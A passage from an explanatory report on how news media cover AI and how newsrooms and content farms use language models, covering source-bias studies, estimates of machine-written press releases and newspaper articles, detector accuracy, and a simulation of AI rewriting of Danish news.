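Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its drawbacks. In 52 articles, everyone quoted had a stake in the product, such as company staff or university researchers describing a system they had built. Of these articles, 71% gave more weight to benefits. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted somebody without a stake, and 12% among the 41 articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

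Quoting a company does not necessarily cause favourable coverage, because the subject of a story could account for both the choice of source and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the manufacturer, while one covering biased software may call a campaigner. Vicsek and colleagues did not run an experiment that could separate the effect of the source from that of the subject.

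The three newspapers also treated similar sources differently. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times still emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists had added criticism of their own, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. Over the whole sample, drawbacks dominated in half of The Washington Post's articles and 27% of the Journal's. Grand promises about AI were rare in all three newspapers and usually came from people in the industry, in a sentence or two.

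Quoting professors instead of executives might change the tone of coverage less than critics hope. Benefits dominated in 51% of the articles with a company source and in 43% of those with an expert from outside business. Zai and colleagues found that scientists tended to speak in favour of AI, while campaign groups, citizens and non-scientific experts were the most critical. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 American articles. Editors who want a wider range of opinion will probably get more of it from campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts than from more computer scientists.

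### Press releases written with language models

Companies now write some of their press releases with large language models, which newsrooms also use to rewrite them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues examined 537,413 corporate press releases from three American distributors, covering January 2022 to September 2024, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (*Patterns*, October 2025).

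The researchers did not try to decide whether a particular release came from a machine. They estimated what share of a large collection did. They began with human text from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and had a GPT model generate comparable text. Some words turn up more often in the generated text, and newer writing can be treated as a mixture of the two kinds:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

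α is the share of sentences that a language model wrote or substantially changed. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 2% of sentences in new releases, then α is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. In the actual method, α is estimated from many words together, as the value that makes the observed text most likely.

By September 2024, the estimated share of machine text was 23.8% for the distributor Newswire and 16.5% for PR Newswire. PRWeb's share was around 15% in January 2024, when its data end. Growth was fastest in 2023, then levelled off. Liang and colleagues suggest that most companies willing to use the tools may have already adopted them, or that newer models and more careful editing had made machine text harder to detect.

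Science and technology releases, the category that includes AI, had the highest share of language-model text of any subject on PR Newswire and PRWeb in late 2023, at 16.8% on both. The share in business releases was slightly lower, at 14.0% on PR Newswire and 15.6% on PRWeb.

The claim that AI writes "nearly a quarter" of press releases comes from the study. The publisher's announcement, which appears in Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, applied that figure to releases on all three platforms. In the study, the figure is a share of text, and only Newswire's share is that high. A share of 24% could mean that a model wrote 24% of the releases in full or that every company used one for 24% of its sentences, and the method cannot distinguish between these cases.

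Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine text in known proportions. For Newswire releases, it estimated 2.3% machine text when the true share was zero and 27.4% when the true share was 25%. Those estimates are two to three points too high, which would put the true share behind Newswire's 23.8% at about 21%. But the method misses machine text that people have heavily edited, so James Zou, one of the researchers, said on Scimex that the figures were probably a lower bound.

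The company chooses the facts in a press release whether a person or a model drafts it, so it is still the author in the most important sense. Liang and colleagues warn that models may make it easier to fill releases with generic language and leave out sensitive information. Releases may also start to sound alike if many companies use the same few models, but the researchers did not measure this. They also did not track what newsrooms did with the releases, so their data don't show how much machine-written text ended up in the news.

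### Is coverage uniformly positive?

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, suggested in his review *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that uncritical coverage of AI was more typical than stories about killer robots. He cited a British study, a Canadian report that found few critical voices in the established press, and a survey of 30 studies in which most researchers had found largely positive evaluations of AI.

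Most of that research predates ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage in the six months before and after the chatbot's launch, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language sites. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, journalists linked AI with danger more often, and experts and political leaders became more prominent. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers covered AI more critically between 2020 and 2023 than earlier researchers had assumed. So the older finding of uncritical coverage may have been fair for its time but may not describe news after 2022 well.

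*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether newspapers around the world tell the same story about AI. It draws on 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same search but were about something else, and served as a comparison.

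Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" as caution, and words such as "progress", "growth" and "efficiency" as innovation. People who checked a sample of 100 articles rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly or moderately.

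North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. To see how much of this gap came from the general tone of North American news, the researchers adjusted for whether the models had rated each article negative, neutral or positive, in effect comparing articles with the same rating. The gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper explains the remaining gap.

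The comparison articles seem to support their explanation. The estimated chance of a negative rating was 40.8% for North American articles on other subjects and 33.1% for those on AI. In the other three regions, it was 15% to 25% for other subjects and 13% to 15% for AI. On these figures, North American newspapers are more negative in general, but less negative about AI than about other subjects.

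But Piper and Pearman's published prompts asked the models how each story represented AI, not how negative the story was overall. A newspaper that distrusts AI will publish more stories with cautionary morals and also get more negative ratings. Adjusting for the ratings therefore removes some of the attitude the researchers wanted to measure, so the adjusted gap of 5.0 points may be too low. The wording also makes ratings of the comparison articles hard to interpret, because those articles were not about AI. The 15.1-point gap is good evidence that viewpoints differ between regions, but the claim that general negativity explains most of it is less well supported.

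The sample's regional labels also cover only part of each region's press. "China" consists of the Hong Kong-based South China Morning Post and the state-owned China Daily, and all 12 organisations publish in English. Readers of the Chinese-language or Hindi press may see quite different stories.

### Which dangers get attention

Two newspapers can be equally worried about AI but focus on different harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined this in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They used GPT-4o to find the harms in each article, summarise them and sort them into seven categories. This left 12,385 articles that described at least one harm.

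Coverage of socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as inequality or lost jobs, varied most clearly between countries. It appeared in 44.6% of articles from South Africa, 37.3% from the United States and 25.1% from Israel. Deliberate misuse, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, got the most attention in Australia (38.6%) and the least in the United States (31.1%). Privacy and security was the only category that showed no statistically significant difference.

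The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table gives the share of articles that covered each type of harm in the outlets furthest to the left and right.

| Type of harm | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
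| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more often than left-leaning outlets, but the two groups disagreed about who was being harmed. A count by category alone would have missed this. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

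The comparison includes fairly few articles from the right, about 460 of the 7,893 American ones. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so their results describe free news sites better than subscription newspapers.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study covering 27 countries, found more agreement. Societal risks, including job losses and political manipulation, were the most common type in all six world regions, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles, from 43.0% in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. Existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%. Right-leaning outlets covered them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against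 6.8%).

The agreement comes partly from the broad categories. An African article about call-centre jobs and a European one about election deepfakes both count as societal risk. GPT-4o was also less accurate here than in the six-country study, and the researchers dropped half of their 12 categories because the model did not identify them reliably enough. They, too, used only English-language news.

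### Same sources, different opinions

In AI news, the evidence for sameness is strongest for sources. Companies dominate the quotations in British, Indonesian and American samples, and a handful of academics, many with company ties, received most of the press attention given to academics before 2020. These counts show that journalists rely on the same type of source, but seldom that different outlets quote the same person about the same event. Fifty articles that each quote a different chief executive would share an industry bias without all repeating one company's story.

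The claim that the whole news supply shares one viewpoint is much harder to defend, because the regional studies and the contrast between The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal count against it. Outlets within one country and political camp may still agree closely with one another, but averages for large groups of newspapers cannot show this.

Hardly any evidence about wording is specific to AI. No published study appears to have measured how much AI news comes from agencies, although there are many general estimates of agency copy. The closest evidence is indirect. Canavilhas and Essenfelder, in *Apocalypse or Redemption*, found that five Portuguese newspapers often reused sources from other texts in their AI coverage. Nkoala, Matsilele and Ndlovu (2025), in *AI hype through an African lens*, analysed 724 articles from 26 African countries, and a summary in Daily Maverick (2025)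 mentions a clear pattern in who wrote the articles and where outlets placed them. Authorship data might show reliance on agencies, but it is only a first step towards measuring how much text came from them.

Researchers who study viewpoints in AI news often discard the articles that would show how much of the coverage is copied. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles and removed 4,827 (31%) as full or near duplicates. That share is not an estimate of copying, because their overlapping search terms had returned some articles more than once and one of the 18 sites, MSN, republishes other outlets' work. Zai and colleagues used only print editions to avoid duplicates, and Allaham and colleagues filtered out news aggregators and press release distributors.

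These choices make sense for a study of opinions, since one widely copied article would otherwise count many times, but they also remove the evidence of how widely outlets copied it. To measure how much AI stories depend on news agencies, researchers would have to make the same comparison that Boumans and colleagues made for Dutch news in general.

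## How newsrooms use language models to produce stories

When a press release or wire story reaches a newsroom, a language model may rewrite it. Some publishers have built tools for this, and some reporters paste their drafts into a chatbot. Some websites with hardly any staff publish whatever a model produces. Few newspapers tell readers which articles a model helped write, so researchers estimate the total with software that analyzes the published text.

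### The audit of American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Russell and colleagues ran each article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for the widely quoted total of 9%. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

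The average hides large differences.

| Articles | Share labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | Over 15% each |
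| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | Under 1% each |

News about AI often falls under science and technology, so that row is the most relevant here, but it covers only about 1% of the sample, or roughly 1,800 articles. Pangram flagged about 300 of them. A second language model sorted the articles by topic and agreed with human readers 77% of the time. Single owners may also raise the flagged share, since Pangram flagged 67.7% of Boone's science and technology articles.

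The gap between large and small papers is real, but a minority of small papers accounts for most of the AI text at papers of that size. When Russell and colleagues calculated each paper's share separately, the average was 8.5% at the smaller papers, but half of those had less than 3%, and many published no detectable AI text. The comparison included only 24 papers with a circulation above 100,000. The circulation figures date mainly from 2019 and cover about half of the newspapers.

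The sample may also push the 9% figure up. The researchers could use only papers with a working news feed, and they took at most 50 articles from a paper on each visit. Big dailies publish far more than that, so large papers, which use less AI, probably make up a smaller share of the sample than of the news Americans read.

The 31% for other languages comes mostly from Spanish-language articles. To check whether machine translation might have raised this figure, Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages with GPT-4.1 and scored them again. Translation usually lowered the AI score, so it is unlikely to explain the high share, although they tested only one translation model.

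In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, and Pangram almost never flagged regular columnists. A year later, the news site Semafor ran a month of guest submissions to the same papers through Pangram. According to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), 10 of the 310 submissions were at least 80% AI and another 40 were partly AI. Semafor's counts covered only guest writers, so they don't show how much the share of AI writing on the opinion pages has grown.

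### False claims in flagged articles

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-labeled articles and 5 of the human-labeled ones. An article in The Advocate-Messenger about the newspaper's own history wrongly described it as printing five days a week instead of two. Another article's quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript, though most were close.

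Reporters made both kinds of mistake before language models existed, so a false claim in a flagged article may not have come from the model. A minority of small papers publishes most of the flagged text, so limited editing could also explain part of the difference. But the gap between 41 and 5 is too wide to be chance, and editing would have to be very poor to explain all of it.

### How the detector works

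Pangram is a language model trained to classify text. It splits an article into segments, estimates the probability that a machine wrote each one, and combines the estimates into one score and a label. An article counts as mixed if some segments look human-written and others look machine-written. Russell and colleagues also counted articles labeled "possibly AI" or "likely AI" as mixed, so part of the 3.9% may reflect uncertain classification rather than shared authorship.

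Pangram's developer reports a false alarm rate of 0.001% on news text, or one human article in 100,000. Outside researchers measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also checked 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram had flagged five of them, or 0.1%. Even at that rate, the whole audit would contain fewer than 190 false alarms, compared with the 17,059 articles that Pangram flagged.

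Russell and colleagues ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed on 392 of the first group and 490 of the second. They attributed most of the disagreement to differences in how the detectors treat text that mixes human and AI writing. Because unflagged articles outnumber flagged ones by about ten to one, the two detectors could disagree about thousands of articles and still produce similar totals. The audit is therefore better evidence about newspapers in general than about any one reporter.

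Two of the audit's eight authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. Spero co-founded the company, according to a press release reprinted by FE News (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, identifies him as Pangram's chief executive and uses the detector to track AI content farms. The company benefits when a study finds that AI text is common and that its product can detect it. The paper discloses the affiliation, and outside tests of the detector make the result more credible than the company's own figure would.

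Detectors can't identify who used the model. If a company drafts a press release with ChatGPT and a newspaper pastes it in unchanged, Pangram should flag the article as if the paper had used AI itself. Liang and colleagues estimated that machines had written a substantial part of the text in corporate press releases by 2024, so some of the 9% may have come from outside the newsroom. Russell and colleagues saw this happen with quotations, finding 1,376 articles with at least one long quotation that looked machine-written, including a Calexico Chronicle article that the detector otherwise classified as human-written.

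### AI text in shared stories

In their audit, Russell and colleagues used cosine similarity to find 16,580 articles that closely resembled others in the collection. The Associated Press supplied the most, about 4,000. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact or nearly exact copies (a score of at least 0.95) as AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of the looser matches (0.85 to 0.95).

AI rewriting would produce this pattern. A newspaper that prints wire copy unchanged publishes the agency's text, which seems to contain little detectable AI writing. If the paper has a model rework the story, the match is looser and the text sets off the detector. But the fourth most common byline among the matching articles was Advance Local Weather Alerts, and weather alerts resemble one another even when nobody has rewritten a story. The researchers did not separate the two explanations.

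### Newer measurements

The audit's data are now more than a year old. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), on the project's own site, reports that the team has added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer Pangram model, but it gives no new overall share.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent figure. Four of the researchers also worked on the 2025 audit, including Emi of Pangram Labs. They gathered 1,000 news articles published after the newest models came out, so that no model could have seen them in training. Pangram 4.1 labelled 812 of the articles human. The remaining 19% is twice the share in the 2025 audit, but the researchers chose the articles to test detectors, not to measure AI use in newspapers, so the figure cannot show that AI use has doubled.

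In the same work, Pangram 4.1 raised no false alarms on 9,687 texts known to be written by people, and general-purpose models such as Gemini 4 Carbon now do about as well when simply asked whether a text is AI-written. Rewriting is harder to detect. In a smaller test, the leading commercial models recognised about 96% to 99% of texts that a model had written from scratch, but only 77% to 81% of texts that a model had rewritten or polished for a human author. Some of those edits were tiny, so missing them hardly matters. Still, a count based on detectors probably misses a larger share of AI rewrites of existing news than of articles that a model wrote from a short prompt.

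Estimates for the web as a whole run higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for the errors of two detectors and estimated that about 24% of pages had AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, much like the contrast between large and small newspapers. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reported signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported a count by the company Graphite in which mostly AI-written pieces had levelled off at around half of new articles and listicles. These estimates cover small-business pages and lists as well as news, so they are a poor guide to newsrooms.

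### Tools that publishers have built

The most direct use of a model is to make more versions of stories a newsroom already has. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes how McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to turn a finished staff story into alternate versions for different audiences. The reporters who worked on the original must review each version before it runs, but this review does not catch every error.

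A negotiator for McClatchy told the newsroom's union that the tool gives journalists more time for original reporting because they no longer write the versions of a story by hand. A reporter still has to check each machine version against the original notes, which reduces the time saved. All the versions use the same interviews, so unless journalists spend the saved time on reporting, the paper publishes more articles without adding any facts.

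Since 2025 the Independent in London has also published AI summaries of its own articles on its Bulletin site and app, with human editors in charge. *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* (Ponsford, 2026) also describes how the company converted articles and pictures from its 40-year archive into data that software can search by meaning. An AI agent then shows a journalist what the paper has written about a subject before and offers to add some of it, and the journalist decides whether to use it. This could make coverage more varied, because it draws on material that other outlets lack.

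The Independent's chief executive, Christian Broughton, said that editors who make full use of the tools are six times more "economically productive" than those who don't. His figure is about money and doesn't show whether the articles are any better.

Other tools start from text written outside the newsroom. Gannett, which owns USA Today and hundreds of other American papers, has one called Espresso. According to GBH's *Local Gannett-owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025), it drafts articles from community announcements, and a reporter at several papers near Boston had published the results under her byline. Such announcements fill a small paper's calendar and seldom contain anything to dispute. The method is riskier for a company's claims about its product, because the company chooses the facts and the model's polished prose gives an editor less reason to suspect that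 nobody has checked them.

Advance Publications uses language models to write weather stories, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather articles in the audit (74.4% in the paper's first version). Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quotes the note under one such story on PennLive, an Advance site in Pennsylvania. According to the note, generative AI produced the first draft, and staff reviewed and edited it.

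Another Advance site, Cleveland.com, publishes some articles under the byline "Cleveland.com Express Desk". According to the desk's biography, quoted in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), the desk uses AI tools to help produce content, and staff review and edit the result. Readers cannot tell from this whether the tools start with a reporter's notes, a press release or another outlet's story. The byline drew attention in September 2026, after the site put the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon, on a story she had neither written nor read.

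### Chatbots in everyday use

Much AI use happens outside such systems. In the 2025 audit, 1,453 of 34,608 writers had at least one flagged article. Russell and colleagues picked ten reporters with several flagged articles, nearly all of them with long careers, and collected 20,132 pieces they had written. The detector, Pangram, flagged almost none of the pieces from before ChatGPT and 40% of those from 2025. Because the researchers chose the ten for their flagged articles, the 40% figure describes heavy users and can't be generalized to the average reporter.

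Chatbot remarks that journalists forgot to delete give some idea of what they use AI for. In May 2026 the Telegraph published an article on Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping that included a paragraph offering two extra subheadings. In July Marie Claire Australia published a remark that one version of a sentence felt tighter and more like a magazine. Its publisher said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which company policy allowed. The same month, Bristol Live published a Facebook post in which the chatbot said it had rewritten a text into a "punchy, scannable format".

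All three cases come from Tobitt's list, and in each the model changed the style of a story whose facts came from elsewhere. Rules for such use differ from paper to paper. The Financial Times bars AI from writing article text except in special cases, while The Wall Street Journal uses it to summarise and translate articles, and a journalist reviews the output.

### Sites run almost wholly by AI

The most automated websites use a model for nearly everything. Russell and colleagues found one, the Argonaut, in their newspaper sample. Its reporters appeared to be invented, and Pangram labelled its articles AI-generated throughout.

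According to Tobitt's summary of a September 2026 investigation by the magazine Futurism, Brown Brothers Media bought established sites, including Veg Out and Space Daily, and effectively replaced dozens of writers with generative AI. Many articles carried the names and biographies of people who did not exist. Justin Brown told Futurism that this had been wrong, that the company had stopped it in May, and that human editors now approved every article. Futurism still found what looked like fully AI-written pieces, including personal essays, under bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team". One article from April began with a line of model output stating that it had its sources and would now write. AV Club's *Read This* emphasised that the company had exploited both Google and writers in Southeast Asia. Brown Brothers reportedly stopped publishing after Futurism's report.

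Local sites more often take their stories from working newsrooms. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, cites an example found by Press Gazette. London News North reported that a school in Enfield, a borough of London, would become apartments for older people. The story seems to have come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut daily, and to be about the town of Enfield in that state. A Connecticut paper has little need to specify which Enfield it means, so the software probably matched the story to London by name alone.

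The website North London News published what looked like rewrites of articles from the Barnet Post, MyLondon and The Standard. Tobitt noticed in *London news website publishes misleading 'AI-generated fiction'* that several had the subheading "Inverted Pyramid Structure", a journalism term for putting the most important facts first. The subheading was apparently left over from the prompt or the model's reply. The Enfield Dispatch complained in *How AI is polluting the internet* that the site had also added invented quotations and councillors to stories it took from others, including the Dispatch.

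These operations now exist in many places, and some have grown large:

- In Virginia, Hagi (2026), in *AI-powered websites summarize, repost local journalism in Harrisonburg and beyond*, found a site that had summarised an article from the Daily News-Record. It belongs to a network aimed at cities across the United States.
- In northern Michigan, the AI outlet Prism News rewrites local reporting, according to Howard (2026), in *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting*.
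- The podcast network DNN publishes 11,000 episodes a day. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* analysed more than 100 and found that they often shared facts, structure and even phrases with news articles that had appeared minutes earlier.
- In French alone, more than 15,000 AI news sites exist, and fewer than 300 operators run most of them, as Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports.

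An article can carry a person's byline even if that person did none of the reporting. The company Nota ran a network of local news sites and claimed that its editorial staff wrote and fact-checked every story, but one staff member had put other outlets' stories through Nota's own AI tools and published the results under his byline. The journalism institute Poynter found more than 70 examples, which used work by at least 53 journalists from 29 outlets (Axios, *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*, 2026). Nota took the sites down in April 2026.

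AI-run sites can also add to local coverage. Nanopress, which Kennedy (2026) considers the best-intentioned of the recent projects, sends morning newsletters to more than 70 communities around Boston. The newsletters draw on news organisations, but also on local governments and civic groups that a shrinking press may no longer cover. Nanopress competes with other AI news networks. In November Kennedy cited a local reporter's count of four in Lexington, Massachusetts, which also has a newsroom of human reporters.

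Daily News, which launched in October 2026, uses software to turn transcripts of municipal meetings and government documents into articles. Its sister company, Citizen Portal, collects the records. An editor pays at least $299 a month to run a town's edition and can change the articles as much or as little as they like. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* found 45 editions in early December. One man edits three of them, for San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, in four to six hours a day. Eleven have no local editor. The software scores each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning only after publication.

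Unlike a rewritten local newspaper story, a language model's summary of a council meeting that no reporter attended gives readers facts they would otherwise not have. But the transcript it summarises contains only what people said. If a mayor misstates the cost of a bridge, the article will probably repeat the figure unless the editor calls someone who knows the correct one.

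## What happens to coverage when language models rewrite it

A language model that rewrites another outlet's article adds a new text but no new reporting. If many outlets work this way, coverage of an event could become more alike because they all draw on the same few articles, or more varied because the copies no longer match word for word. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated AI rewriting with a year of Danish articles, since nobody can observe one country's news both with and without it. Their 2026 revision compares three models and seven sets of instructions.

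### A simulated year of Danish news

Johansen and Baumann started with 104,761 articles that Danish news organisations published online in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's launch. They used software to group each day's articles by topic, which produced a total of 9,267 topics, each roughly a single news event such as a football match. They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles in each topic with text from a language model.

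For each article it removed, the program randomly picked another article on the same topic, and the model rewrote that one for the outlet that had lost its article. If the program removed a regional paper's report on a strike, for example, the model might turn the public broadcaster's report into a version for the regional paper. In other runs, the model combined two articles.

In their standard instruction, the researchers asked for a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" version in the outlet's usual style, at the same length as the original. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and two models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

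They also tested whether the effect depends on how varied the original news was. Danish outlets print a lot of copy from the national agency, Ritzau, so the real coverage of 2022 was fairly uniform. To get a more varied starting point, the researchers removed every article with a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 to a Ritzau item from about the same day, the threshold Boumans and colleagues had used in the Netherlands. That left 51,005 articles on 5,338 topics.

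### Measuring variety within a topic

The study's main measure is also a cosine similarity, but one that compares the meaning of full articles as well as their wording. Suppose three newspapers, A, B and C, report the same court ruling. The software scores each pair:

- A and B: 0.90
- A and C: 0.80
- B and C: 0.70

The topic's similarity is the average of the three, 0.80. The researchers calculated this for every topic and then averaged the results, so an event with five articles counted as much as one with twenty. A lower score means more varied coverage. The real Danish news scored 0.838, and the news without agency copy scored 0.762.

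The score cannot show what makes two articles different. New facts would lower it, but presenting the same facts in a different order and tone might too. As a check, 1,201 Danes each rated the similarity of a human-written snippet and an AI rewrite, and people also rated the pairs with higher scores as more alike. There were only five pairs, so the survey shows little more than that higher scores tend to go with greater perceived similarity.

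### Why rewriting had opposite effects

In the real coverage, rewriting individual articles made the news more varied with all three models, whatever share of articles they replaced. When the models replaced half the articles, average similarity fell from 0.838 to 0.820 with GPT-4o and to 0.809 with DeepSeek. In the coverage without agency copy, the same instructions raised average similarity by 0.019 to 0.044.

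Both can happen if, for example, newspapers A, B and C cover an event and the program replaces C's article with a model's rewrite of A's.

| Situation | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three print the same agency story | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, after C's article becomes a rewrite of A's | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Each paper sends its own reporter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
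| The same, after C's article becomes a rewrite of A's | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

These numbers are invented but close to the measured ones. In the coverage without agency copy, GPT-4o's rewrites had an average similarity of 0.91 to their source articles and 0.70 to other people's articles. Human-written articles had an average similarity of 0.74 to each other.

When three papers print the same agency story and a language model rewrites one paper's copy, almost any change makes that copy less like the others, but the papers still have only one piece of reporting between them. When each paper has its own reporter and one paper runs a model's rewrite of another paper's story instead of its own, its original report is lost and a near-copy takes its place.

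Johansen and Baumann tested whether replacing articles could have increased variety without any rewriting. They repeated the replacements but inserted the chosen human article unchanged. Similarity in the real coverage rose to 0.856, so copying alone made the news more alike, and the extra variety came from the rewriting. Within the real coverage, GPT-4o's articles differed most from the others in the third of topics where journalists' articles were most alike. In the third where journalists' articles differed most, GPT-4o's articles resembled the rest more than the remaining human articles did.

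The changes are modest. DeepSeek's drop of 0.029 is a little over a third of the 0.076 gap between the two starting points. Some of that gap comes from topics that outlets covered almost entirely with agency copy. On topics in both sets, the gap is 0.035, and rewriting half of the articles narrowed it by 0.010 to 0.021.

Rewriting an agency article with a language model makes a country's news slightly more varied if the outlet would otherwise have printed the agency's text, but more alike if it would have sent a reporter. Either could be true of AI news, since the share of it that is agency copy is unknown.

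### Combining two articles

When the model combined two articles, similarity in the real coverage hardly changed, by 0.01 at most. In the more varied coverage, similarity rose by 0.010 to 0.021 when half of the articles came from a model.

The effect of combining two articles depended on how different they were. When they were nearly identical, the combined version was further from the rest of the coverage than its sources, much like a rewrite of a single article. When they differed, it was closer to the rest because it blended the features that had set them apart.

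Danish politics offers a test of this because most parties belong to either a red or a blue bloc. In the varied coverage, GPT-4o's combined articles made coverage of topics involving both blocs more alike, by 0.015, and coverage of topics involving one bloc slightly less alike, by 0.011. This contrast seems to arise mostly because articles on two-bloc topics differed more to start with, and it shrank sharply when the researchers allowed for that.

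In 238 cases, the models combined one article that named politicians only from the red bloc with another that named politicians only from the blue bloc. Of the combined articles, 83% named politicians from both blocs, though the researchers did not check whether they also kept the politicians' arguments. Still, someone who reads a single newspaper could find a wider range of people in the combined article than in either source, even as newspapers in general become more alike.

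The combined articles were more likely to leave out details that only one newsroom had found, and an exclusive interview is a detail of this kind. They kept 78% to 83% of the people, places and organisations that both sources named, but only 42% to 47% of those that one source named. The combined articles also resembled each other more than journalists' articles did. GPT-4o's articles had an average similarity of 0.830 to each other when they made up half of the real coverage, compared with 0.769 for human-written articles.

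### What the instructions changed

Johansen and Baumann then gave DeepSeek other instructions that a newsroom might use. The table shows how these instructions changed the similarity of the real coverage when the model replaced half of the articles with rewrites of single sources.

| Instruction | Change from 0.838 |
|---|---|
| Summarise the key facts in about 200 words, as a news agency would | −0.046 |
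| Standard instruction, without naming the outlet | −0.035 |
| Standard instruction | −0.029 |
| Rewrite, but preserve all named sources, figures, chronology and claims | −0.007 |
| Make only minor editorial adjustments | +0.001 |

About half of the standard instruction's effect came from the request to restructure and expand. Rewrites stayed closer to the source and to other coverage when the instruction named the outlet, the opposite of what an editor might expect.

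The figure for agency-style summaries is the least certain. The researchers rescored the articles with two other neural networks, whose scores differed most from the main network's on the summaries. In runs that combined two articles, the main network's scores showed a clear fall in similarity, while the others showed almost none.

In the coverage without agency copy, every instruction made the news more alike when the model worked from one article. Similarity rose by between 0.012 for agency-style summaries and 0.065 for minor adjustments, an instruction close to plain copying. Whether similarity rose or fell therefore almost always depended on the original coverage, although the instructions mostly determined the size of the change.

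### Three rounds of rewriting

A rewritten story can become the source for another outlet. To imitate this, Johansen and Baumann ran three rounds of rewriting on the real coverage with DeepSeek and the standard instruction. Articles from earlier rounds stayed in the collection, so the model could rewrite its own output.

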